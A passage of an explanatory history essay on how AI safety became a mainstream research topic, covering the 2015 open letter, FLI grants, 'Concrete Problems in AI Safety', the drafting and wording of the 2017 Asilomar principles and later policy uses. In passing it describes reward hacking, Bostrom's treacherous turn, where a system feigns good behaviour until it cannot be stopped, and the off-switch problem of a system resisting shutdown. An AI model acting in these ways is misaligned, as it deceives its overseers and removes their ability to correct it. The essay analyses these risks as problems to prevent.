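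The participants did not agree on a remedy. Selman told them that more researchers now saw human-level AI approaching, but that there was "no consensus on what should be done about this". He also said the rules of the 1975 conference would be hard to copy, because the biologists had faced immediate risks that they could reduce with physical containment. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but the same technology also steered self-driving cars. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into the systems themselves, such as provable limits on their behaviour, or separate programs to monitor them as they ran.

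### A letter that sceptics could sign

Soon after the conference, FLI published an open letter that Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute had first drafted. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported over 70 signatories on 11 January, and the total eventually passed 11,000. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), recommends "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial" and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Its strongest language about risk is the phrase "potential pitfalls". The letter does not mention superintelligence or extinction, or call for a halt or slowdown.

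An accompanying document gave the details. The version published in the AAAI's magazine, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), begins with short-term questions about jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. It then divides the technical work into verification, validity, security and control. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, and validity means making sure that the specification is what people actually want. Security means keeping intruders from manipulating the system, and control means being able to correct it once it is running.

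"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" illustrates a validity failure with a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. An engineer could prove that the robot follows its instructions perfectly, but the proof wouldn't prevent this behavior, because the mistake is in the instructions. This is the same problem as Norbert Wiener's bottle factory, on a scale that engineers would find plausible.

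Russell and colleagues included superintelligence among their long-term priorities and argued for studying it. They observed that researchers disagreed widely about whether machines would surpass people at most cognitive tasks, but that few would confidently call the probability negligible. Experts had been wrong before, as when the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. They argued that a non-negligible probability was enough to justify a modest investment in research, just as people insure their homes without expecting them to burn down.

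A sceptic could accept all this and still think the risk very small. The comparison with insurance is imperfect because an insurer will pay if the house burns down, whereas nobody knew whether research done in 2015 would help the builders of a superintelligence. The argument supports spending a little to find out, which is roughly what the letter's signatories asked for.

The mild wording let people with very different views sign. Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed, as did Etzioni, Tom Mitchell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Two months later, several signatories dismissed the danger in Popular Science. LeCun stressed that even human-level AI was a difficult goal. Dileep George, a co-founder of the AI company Vicarious, said that the field was a long way from building anything that should concern the public. Bengio worried that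 fear-mongering might put off students and investors, or lead "crazy people" to attack researchers. All three could hold these views and still want AI systems to do what people want, to be "robust", which is an ordinary engineering goal, and to be "beneficial", which hardly anyone opposes.

Some of the letter's supporters hoped it would calm people down. Selman told Popular Science that the press always chose the extreme angle of AI taking over, and that the letter was meant to show "it's not that big of a worry for us". He thought "a few people" should work on the runaway scenario, and that they would first have to define the problem. Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. She had wanted to present AI researchers as responsible people.

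Researchers had tried to reassure the public but, as in 2009, set off alarm instead. Littman (2015), a computer scientist at Brown University, complained about one of the headlines, "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence". He wrote that machines enslaving humanity was a trope of science fiction and would probably never happen. The signatures are good evidence that leading researchers considered safety a legitimate subject, but very little evidence of how many of them feared superintelligence.

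### What Musk's donation paid for

On 15 January Musk promised FLI $10 million for research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, reprinted in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015). "I agree with them." FLI later credited the letter with persuading him to give. The letter may have affected the timing, but Musk needed little persuading, since he had been warning about AI for months and had spoken at the conference. In a video he said that civilisation might not recover from some of the possible outcomes. Popular Science had just published its article explaining that the letter was not about such outcomes, and had to add an update.

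Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that FLI received about 300 applications asking for roughly $100 million in total. In July it chose 37 projects to share about $7 million. Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million, payable in equal parts over three years. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. FLI kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for later work.

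The projects covered as wide a range as the letter. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists three on teaching machines what people prefer by letting them observe human behaviour. Manuela Veloso, a member of the 2009 panel, received money for systems that explain their decisions. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI, wanted learning systems to recognise when they face a situation they cannot handle. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 for a study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control.

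Some of the money went to work on superintelligence. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, had a project on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values. The largest sum in the published examples, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre that would study the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) announced a $49,310 grant that kept her small project going for another year. AI Impacts later ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers' opinions.

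The $7 million grant programme mattered because professors no longer had to join a specialist institute to be paid for work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy called it the first set of grants that explicitly sought to fund mainstream academic research on the subject. The sum was small compared with the $400 million that Google had reportedly paid for DeepMind. Open Philanthropy also admitted that the research might turn out to be useless, and that some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn. Deep learning, the technique behind the recent progress, was somewhat under-represented among the winners.

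### How safety became a machine-learning topic

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) described safety problems in terms that deep-learning researchers used every day. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and the first, Dario Amodei, now heads Anthropic. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harm that comes from designing a system badly.

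The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described five research problems, using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot may knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter, which is a side effect. It may also find a way to score points without making the room any cleaner, such as dumping its dirt and collecting it again, which is reward hacking. Its owners can't check everything it does, so it has to learn to behave well from occasional supervision. While it learns by trial and error, it must avoid dangerous experiments such as putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Finally, a robot trained in an office may do something dangerous on a factory floor, where conditions are different.

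Each problem is harder than it looks. An engineer could penalise the robot for breaking vases. But *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which calls the paper a landmark, points out that a complex environment contains too many kinds of "vases" to list. To be careful with all of them, the robot would need to know how much everything around it is worth compared with its task. The paperclip machine has the same defect as the clumsy robot, because its goal leaves out nearly everything people care about.

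Researchers could run experiments on problems like these. In 2009 the strongest reason for ignoring the worry had been that nobody had a system to test, but that was no longer true of side effects and reward hacking. Researchers later built the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple simulated worlds, including one in which a program has to cross a space without changing it irreversibly. Another group had some success with a method that treats the programmer's stated goal as incomplete. MIRI, which had mostly worked on abstract theory, also began a project in 2016 on systems that resemble present-day machine learning.

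The paper made this possible partly by leaving out extinction. Its abstract mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence, and comes closest with "forward-looking applications". In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The authors knew that discussion well. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had been in Puerto Rico, and Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy assess FLI's applications. MIT Technology Review described the paper as Google's attempt to find a "middle way" between those who feared superintelligence and those who thought such talk was harming the field.

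In *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), Amodei argued that this approach did not sacrifice the long-term problem, because the research most valuable for AI safety also helps to solve problems that exist today. This is plausible where the future danger is a larger version of a present fault, as with side effects. It is less plausible for Bostrom's treacherous turn, because a cleaning robot that cannot predict its owners' reactions will not pretend to behave well.

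Researchers could now work on safety without believing in the danger that had first inspired the subject, and many preferred not to discuss it. In the summer of 2016 the White House held four symposia on AI. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, watched them all for FLI and noticed how often researchers insisted that the talks cover only short-term issues. FLI had committed its reputation and Musk's money to the idea that the field was starting to take the danger seriously, so it had little reason to exaggerate this resistance.

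## How were the Asilomar AI Principles drafted, and what do they say?

In January 2017 FLI brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where the 2009 panel had met, and asked them what they could agree on. Researchers at the White House symposia a few months earlier had kept insisting on short-term issues, but at Asilomar at least nine in ten participants supported a principle that named "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI. They could agree on this partly because FLI dropped anything during drafting that more than a tenth of them would not support.

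### The conference

The Beneficial AI conference ran from 5 to 8 January, right after a workshop for people with FLI research grants. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists about 155 attendees, so a later critique that puts the number at over 1,000 is mistaken. The sponsors included Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who chaired the 2009 panel, were on the organising committee. At least five members of that panel attended, including Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Kurzweil, who had all been absent in 2009, also attended.

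Technology companies were well represented, with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) also lists guests who worked on quite different problems, including Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher who studied discrimination by data-driven systems, and Peter Asaro, a co-founder of a group campaigning on robot weapons. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) was written by a blogger who said he was unqualified to go. He shared a car from the airport with a United Nations weapons inspector, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and two computer scientists. He noted that most participants were American or European, and that they lacked comparable contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia.

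Friday's talks were mostly about economics and jobs. On Saturday morning the participants discussed whether and how anyone would build human-level AI, and in the afternoon they attended a session called "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" Sunday morning covered law, policy and ethics. Slate Star Codex suggested that this schedule made it easier for cautious researchers to attend. They could tell colleagues that they were going to hear about unemployment and biased algorithms, and that they had listened to Musk on superintelligence only because they happened to be there.

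One of the best-received talks was about "breaking the taboo" on safety research. The speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who had studied the subject in secret to hide it from his professor, and then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. If many researchers were in this position, a meeting could change their behaviour without changing their views of the subject, by showing them that others were interested too. The blogger believed the conference did this for alignment research, but he added that the impression of agreement it created was "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He was a sympathetic guest who thanked FLI warmly, so the remark is unlikely to reflect hostility.

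### From a long list to 23 principles

According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers wanted to find out what vision for AI, if any, the research community shared. They read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and reduced it to a set of principles by looking for ideas that overlapped. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended, compared the result to a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), he said he signed partly because FLI had consolidated existing lists, such as those from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE, instead of starting again.

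Before the conference, FLI surveyed the attendees at length, asked them for improvements and further principles, and revised the list significantly. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new draft, improved some principles, added several, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on every version and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

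Some small groups agreed more easily than others. Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex considered most of the draft principles "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch "a bunch of geniuses" debate them. At his table, a philosophy professor explained the moral idea behind each proposal and calmly led the group to an answer. At other tables, he heard, people "did everything short of come to blows". In Conn's *Bart Selman Interview* (2017), Selman said that his lunchtime companions had suggested a few changes but had reacted to most of the principles with "well of course this sounds good".

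FLI's account of the process does not identify the proposals that fell short of 90% support, or give the vote on each one that passed. The rejected proposals would be at least as informative as the principles that passed, because they would show how strong a claim about superintelligence the participants were willing to support.

### What a 90% rule does

Suppose 100 people vote on the claim that AI will probably surpass human intelligence within thirty years and that developers should prepare now for losing control of it. Seventy agree and 30 doubt it, so the claim falls 20 votes short of the 90 it needs. Someone then proposes a softer version, that nobody should rule out AI surpassing human intelligence. All 70 believers vote for it as the least they can accept. Of the 30 doubters, 15 vote for it because they don't claim to know the future, and 10 because they dislike setting limits on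 what their field can achieve. The other 5 vote against it because they think it will alarm people, and it passes with 95 votes.

A reader who sees only that 95% of the group supported a statement about machines surpassing people may easily conclude that 95% were worried, when the original split was 70 to 30. The rule restricts the doubters equally, since they would get at most 30 votes for a statement that loss of control was too unlikely to plan for. Any 11 people can block a claim, so the statements most likely to survive are those that neither side strongly objects to.

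The rule also applied to each principle separately, so 90% support for each one does not mean that 90% of voters supported the whole list. If 100 people voted, each of the 23 principles could pass with up to ten votes against it. That allows 230 opposing votes in total, enough for every voter to have opposed two principles. The actual voters presumably agreed with one another more than that.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was one skeptic who accepted the softer wording. In May 2016, he argued that nobody need fear AI systems turning against humanity, because "computers have no hidden goals or secret motivations" (UW CSE, 2016). Eight months later he signed the principles. In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he said he was "a little bit torn". He disliked the wording of many of the principles and regretted that they were not ranked by importance,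 but he thought the spirit of the list was right and that it was worth moving forward with an imperfect text.

Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Weld, who signed the principles, agreed with this one because, as a scientist, he was against unjustified assumptions of any kind. But he thought it implied that superhuman general intelligence might arrive very soon and that people should worry about it now. He called that worry "a distraction" from nearer dangers, and was much more concerned about lost jobs, or about a terrorist who programmed an AI system to kill, than about a system that decided to kill by itself.

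Others accepted the same wording for different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, that safety researchers should prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers do. Guruduth Banavar, a vice-president of IBM Research, by contrast, did not want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become. A stronger text would probably have lost the support of at least one of them.

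FLI was open about these disagreements. It published Weld's objection on the page that introduced the principles to the public, and Conn interviewed signers about their doubts for months afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described the principles as material for discussion and "aspirational goals".

### Research, ethics and values

FLI arranged the principles in three groups. The first five deal with research, the next 13 with ethics and values, and the last five with longer-term issues. The word "superintelligence" appears only in the last principle.

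The first research principle is that AI research should aim to create "beneficial intelligence" rather than "undirected intelligence". Lin generally agreed, but pointed out that few actions benefit everybody, so somebody has to decide whose interests may suffer. The second is that investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, including how to make systems robust, share prosperity, update the law and choose the values that AI should serve. It does not specify how much money, or who should provide it. The third recommends exchanges between researchers and policy-makers, and the fourth recommends a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among developers. Lin doubted whether a single culture was possible in a field open to anyone who could write code. Unlike doctors and architects, AI developers had no licences or professional codes.

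Under Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". This is one of the few principles that identify who should act. It requires cooperation, so a laboratory that was careful on its own would not comply. But the text is weaker than the title, since two laboratories could race as fast as they liked and still comply, provided that neither skipped its safety checks. The principle also does not specify which standards teams should keep, who would inspect them, or what a careful team should do if its rival refused to cooperate.

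Principle 5 relies on AI teams themselves and includes neither national regulation nor international cooperation. Slate Star Codex reported an argument from the conference that shows why this omission matters. If two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the first to finish gains an enormous advantage, each has a strong reason to skip testing, even if both would prefer that everyone tested. Some participants concluded that countries would need regulation at home and cooperation abroad.

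The principles on ethics and values start with safety. AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, and "verifiably so where applicable and feasible". The last phrase means a developer can decide that proof is not feasible. Principle 7 says people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Weld mentioned a case where this would have mattered, in which an automated trading program at the firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. The program was much less intelligent than DeepMind's champion Go program, but it could act on the world very quickly with too few constraints. Principle 8 calls for the same kind of explanation in courts. Slate Star Codex illustrated the problem with a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and learns that nobody can know, even in principle.

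Under principle 9, designers and builders share moral responsibility for how people use and misuse their systems, and under principle 11, those systems should be compatible with human dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. Principles 12 and 13 protect people's liberty and their control over their data. Selman supported control over data but thought it would be incredibly difficult to achieve, because researchers had quickly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous datasets. Two more principles are that AI should benefit as many people as possible and that its economic gains should reach all of humanity. Bengio considered the second a safety issue because he thought people were more likely to misuse AI in a violent and unequal society.

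Under Principle 16, on human control, humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI systems, which still allows them to delegate a great many. Lin did not think people needed to control every decision, but he saw a legal difficulty when they did not. If a driver swerves by reflex into another car, it is an accident, but if a self-driving car does the same thing, its makers have in effect decided the outcome in advance, and the harm can look premeditated. Under Principle 17, those who control highly advanced AI should improve, not subvert, the civic processes that keep a society healthy.

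The 18th principle is that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Weld hoped they would, but he could not see how the principle would work, because each side in a race can blame the other and claim that it is only making its own weapons more accurate. The same objection applies to principle 5.

### Value alignment

Of the ethical principles, the tenth most closely addresses the concern about superintelligence. Under it, developers should design highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation".

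"Can be assured" is a strong requirement, because good behaviour so far would not be enough without grounds for confidence that it would continue. "Throughout" makes the requirement stronger and seems to cover Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until its makers can no longer stop it. But "highly autonomous" narrows the principle. Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who signed the principles, would have extended it to systems that only advise a human who makes the final decision. The principle also does not explain what "human values" are. Lin noted that people have a range of values, some of them bad, so a system could match its owner's values perfectly and still do harm.

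In 2017 nobody knew how to give such an assurance. According to Slate Star Codex, the most advanced idea at the conference was inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer chooses what to reward and the system learns behaviour that earns it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes people's behaviour and infers what their goals seem to be, so nobody has to write human ethics down. But people often act against their own values, and a system might become very good at predicting what they do without learning what they think is right.

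A related idea was to make the system treat each reward as a clue about what people want, and to keep it unsure whether it had understood them. If someone tried to switch it off, it might allow this because the person probably understood human values better than it did. This would avoid the off-switch problem, in which a system resists or seeks a shutdown depending on how many points the shutdown is worth. The technical researchers thought this was possible, but only if they rebuilt reinforcement learning from scratch.

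So principle 10 set a standard that no designer of a highly autonomous system could yet meet. It leaves open whether designers should wait until they can meet it. A signer might take it as a reason not to build such systems, or as a goal for researchers to pursue while building them. Selman said it was very good to state explicitly that systems should have moral principles, "even if we don't know quite what they are".

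### Longer-term issues

Principle 19, "Capability Caution", begins "There being no consensus", which was clearly true of experts in 2017. Signers then agree to "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". They can still think it unlikely that machines will ever match people, but they would break this commitment by insisting that it will never happen. The principle gives no date or probability and does not mention danger.

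The principle is also one-sided, because it covers only assumptions about limits. A lack of consensus would be just as good a reason to avoid strong assumptions that AI will soon become superintelligent. Selman read the principle more evenly. He thought it was wrong to assume either that researchers would reach superhuman AI or that they could not, and he recalled earlier periods of exciting progress in AI that had not continued. But Conn told FLI's readers that the principle meant "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits". That is itself a strong assumption, and nobody who signed the principle had agreed to it.

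Principle 20, "Importance", states that advanced AI "could represent a profound change" on the scale of life's whole history. Because of the word "could", a person can accept the principle's claim while thinking the change very improbable. The change may also be good or bad. The comparison is still enormous, since the history of life is far longer than human history. *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* (Conn 2017) uses fire, farming and the industrial revolution as examples for comparison. The second half of the principle calls for planning for and managing advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", but does not specify whether the care should match the size of the change or be reduced because the change may never happen. Selman took it to mean that some group of people should study the problem, though perhaps not everyone on Earth.

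The 21st principle states that risks from AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones, "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". Only three of the 23 principles use the word "must", and two of them, including this one, are in the last group. Expected impact normally means the harm an event would do multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance has an expected toll of eight. Two people with these different estimates could both sign the principles and still disagree by a factor of a million about how much effort the 21st required.

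Lin agreed with the principle in general but distrusted the arithmetic. He imagined a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001%, and warned that in such cases large numbers would "break the formula every time". If the calculation includes only the eight billion people now alive, his example gives about 80 expected deaths, too few to cause this problem. But if it also includes a hundred trillion people who might otherwise live in the future, the expected loss is a million lives, which can outweigh much more likely disasters. The principle does not specify which population to count.

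Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, objected from the other side. He told Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, that principle 21 was too vague. In his view, the effort people spend on a risk should depend on how much good it would do, so a smaller risk that they can reduce may deserve more attention than a larger one that they cannot. He also said the principle fails to state that people should avoid actions with an appreciable existential risk whenever they can, and that many ways of building superhuman AI, including the usual ones, carry such a risk. His own version referred to "enormous global accident risks" and called for "extraordinary care".

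Soares's version would probably not have reached 90%. Weld asked of the official text, "How could I disagree?", since nobody thinks people should ignore the risks of a technology. But he was uneasy with the implied premise that AI had a significant probability of posing an existential risk, and he did not think people should spend much time worrying about it. Soares's wording would have stated that premise outright.

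Principles 19 to 21 depart clearly from the sceptical 2009 report. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely could still sign all three, so the difference is mainly about how to respond to a small probability. The 2009 panel's subgroup on control wanted to reassure the public, while the 2017 participants agreed to plan in proportion to the risk. Selman, who chaired the 2009 meeting and signed the 2017 principles, told Conn that researchers differed about the size of the risk but that he was "quite certain it's not zero", and that part of the research community should therefore take it seriously.

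The two texts came from different groups, so the contrast between them does not show that the same people changed their minds. FLI invited many people who had long been worried, while the 2009 panel included none of the best-known of them. The 2009 panel had already asked for more research on verifying complex systems, so part of the later agreement was not new.

Principle 22 requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Signers accept that such systems are possible enough to need rules, which is more than the 2009 panel's chairs had conceded. They also accept, at least by implication, that people may build them. The principle does not specify any measures or who would enforce them. The American guidelines that followed the 1975 conference were far more specific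 about containment.

The word "designed" leaves another gap. Omohundro had argued that an advanced system would try to improve itself whether or not its makers intended this, and the principle does not clearly cover a system that does so without being designed to. It is also unclear what would count as self-improvement. If engineers used one AI system to help write the code for the next, they could argue that neither had been designed to improve itself.

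The 23rd and last principle is that people should develop superintelligence only to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit everyone, not just a single country or company. A signer could not consistently support a project to build superintelligence so that one country could dominate the others. But almost any developer can claim to be working for humanity, and the principle provides no one to judge the claim. It also covers only the purpose of superintelligence, not whether its makers can control it, so a well-meaning laboratory that did not know how to control its system would satisfy principle 23, though not principle 10.

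Lin called it perhaps the most ambitious of all the principles, and asked whose ethics people should follow if they had no common set. He thought norms were much better than nothing, but said "we're going to be in for a rough ride" if they were the main line of defence.

### Who signed

FLI published the principles online and invited anyone to sign them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) reported over 1,500 signatures by 31 January. FLI's page now shows 5,720, about half as many as the 2015 open letter received. Fewer than a third of the signatories (1,797) are AI and robotics researchers. An older line lower on the same page gives 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others.

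Musk, Stephen Hawking and Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, signed the principles. The great majority of signers had not been at Asilomar. The 90% figure describes the people who helped choose the wording. Those who signed later could only accept or reject the finished list.

People who accepted the list could care about very different parts of it. When the Future of Life Institute introduced the principles, it quoted nine researchers who had signed. Bengio spoke about inequality, Banavar about personal data, and two others about autonomous weapons. One of those two, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, worried that armies would soon field "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians. Rossi and the Berkeley roboticist Anca Dragan chose value alignment, but Dragan said that robots were not going to revolt and would optimise whatever people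 told them to. Only Yampolskiy urged people to prepare for AI that would become as capable as possible. The institute picked these comments to start a discussion, so they don't show how common each concern was among the signatories.

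## Did the Asilomar principles change what anyone did?

California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018, and FLI based its 2023 pause letter on one of them. These are the best-documented uses of the principles. There is no comparable record of a laboratory delaying, redesigning or abandoning an AI system because of them. The principles may also have changed what researchers felt able to discuss, though this is much harder to trace.

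### California's resolution

California State Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 on 5 April 2018. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors and shows that the Assembly passed the resolution in June and the Senate passed it on 30 August, with no votes against it in either house.

In the resolution *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the California Legislature expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related public policy. The resolution reprints all 23, including those on existential risk and superintelligence, but it places no duty on developers, creates no agency and provides no money. Its only instruction is for the Chief Clerk of the Assembly to send copies to Kiley for distribution. In *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the Future of Life Institute described the vote as historic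 but conceded that the principles set no enforceable policies.

The lawmakers' reasons had little to do with superintelligence. The resolution's preamble mentions image recognition, self-driving vehicles, healthcare and finance. In Techwire's *Kiley*, the sponsor said that AI would shake the foundations of nearly every area of policy, and that the legislature had so far considered it only narrowly. He told FLI that the endorsement would help reinforce California's competitive edge. A legislator could easily have voted for principle 21, on catastrophic and existential risks, as a friendly gesture towards a local industry.

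In June 2023 Assembly member Hoover introduced an almost identical resolution, ACR 96. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction two weeks earlier, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), quoted it. The analysis presented the principles as an alternative to a path that put corporate profits first and that, some feared, could lead to human extinction. None of the 23 principles mentions profits. The analysis also said the resolution did "not speak specifically to the existential threat" in the Center's statement, although principle 21 names existential risks. The analysis therefore told legislators about the fear of extinction, but it described the principles as guidelines for designing technology "ethically and humanely". No organisation registered support or opposition.

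The Assembly adopted the second resolution 74 to 0, but Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) shows no action after 23 August, when the Senate referred the resolution to its judiciary committee. California filed a different resolution that same day. In the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), lawmakers affirmed the principles in the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a document mainly about AI ethics, and committed to examining and implementing them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, appropriations committees had already held back two bills with practical consequences, one to create a state AI office and another to regulate automated decision tools.

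### One list among many

FLI makes much larger claims for the principles than the California vote. It says on one page that they are widely recognised as "formative" for later work on AI ethics and governance, and on another that they are among the "most influential" sets of AI principles. Neither page names a later document that the list shaped. Blue and Hogan, who consider the principles harmful, also believe that the principles set the agenda for later frameworks. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because FLI has an interest in saying that its work mattered and critics have an interest in choosing an important target. Better evidence would be a later text that cites the principles or copies their wording, or a drafter who remembers changing something because of them.

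Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of ethical principles or guidelines for AI, including FLI's, and found that 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 of the 84 and government agencies 18. The timing is consistent with an influence from Asilomar, but AI research and the market for AI were also growing rapidly, and the researchers suggest that the guidelines were a response to that growth.

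The contents of the 84 documents make it less likely that the Asilomar principles strongly influenced them. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice and fairness in 68, avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Fairness often meant preventing biased algorithms, which is absent from the Asilomar list. Harm mostly meant discrimination, violations of privacy or bodily injury. Jobin and colleagues grouped everything they found under eleven principles, and loss of control over advanced AI was not one of them. That concern, the most distinctive part of the Asilomar list, had therefore not become standard in AI guidelines two years later.

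*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 documents, including the Asilomar principles, and found eight common themes, such as accountability, privacy and human control of technology. Superintelligence was not a separate theme. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own AI principles. They cover inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, but don't mention superintelligence or human extinction. The Asilomar principles also cover transparency and safety, but so did most such lists by 2019, so the overlap doesn't show that the OECD took these themes from Asilomar.

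OpenAI's *Charter* (2018), another of the 84 documents, is a more plausible case of influence. Sam Altman, an OpenAI co-founder, had been at Asilomar fifteen months before the company published it. In the charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. This promise serves the same purpose as principle 5, on avoiding races, and is much more specific. But the charter does not cite the principles, and people at OpenAI could have got the idea from Bostrom's book or their own discussions. Influence is likely enough to be worth investigating, but nobody has demonstrated it.

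FLI itself made the clearest later use of the list. As Blue and Hogan describe, FLI's 2023 pause letter called the principles "widely-endorsed" and quoted principle 20, that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life and should be managed with commensurate care. FLI then claimed that this care was missing and concluded that laboratories should pause. The quotation let FLI present its demand as following from something experts had already accepted.

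The letter's argument from principle 20 is weaker than it looks, because the principle's signers had not agreed on how much care would be commensurate, and some may have believed in 2023 that laboratories were already careful enough. Still, citing the principle meant that anyone who had signed it and opposed the pause had to explain why existing precautions were sufficient.

### Race avoidance since 2017

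A laboratory might comply with the principles for its own reasons, or take them seriously and still fall short, so its record of compliance does not show whether the principles influenced it. Three of the principles are specific enough to compare with events up to late 2026.

Under principle 5, teams developing AI should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Anthropic, founded in 2021 by people who had left OpenAI, is the most instructive case. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The promise was unusual because it did not depend on what competitors did.

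Anthropic replaced this policy with a new version on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) both reported that the company had dropped the promise. It would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The change is reasonable in one respect. If a careful company stops and its rivals continue, less careful companies will build the most advanced systems, and the pause may leave everyone worse off. But every company in a close race can make this argument, and if all of them accept it, none will stop. The new condition also keeps the commitment only when a company is far ahead and can pause most easily, and drops it in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

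Even so, it would be very hard to show that Anthropic breached principle 5. The principle requires cooperation, and a promise to pause unilaterally was not cooperation. If the relevant safety standard was Anthropic's own policy, one could say either that the company lowered it or that it openly adopted a new standard and then complied with that. Still, the case is close to what the drafters presumably wanted to prevent.

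Anthropic still paused some work. In August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Altman agreed that this was needed, according to the news agency ANI. More than nine years after Asilomar, the heads of two leading laboratories were still proposing the sort of cooperation principle 5 had called for.

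### Planning for catastrophe

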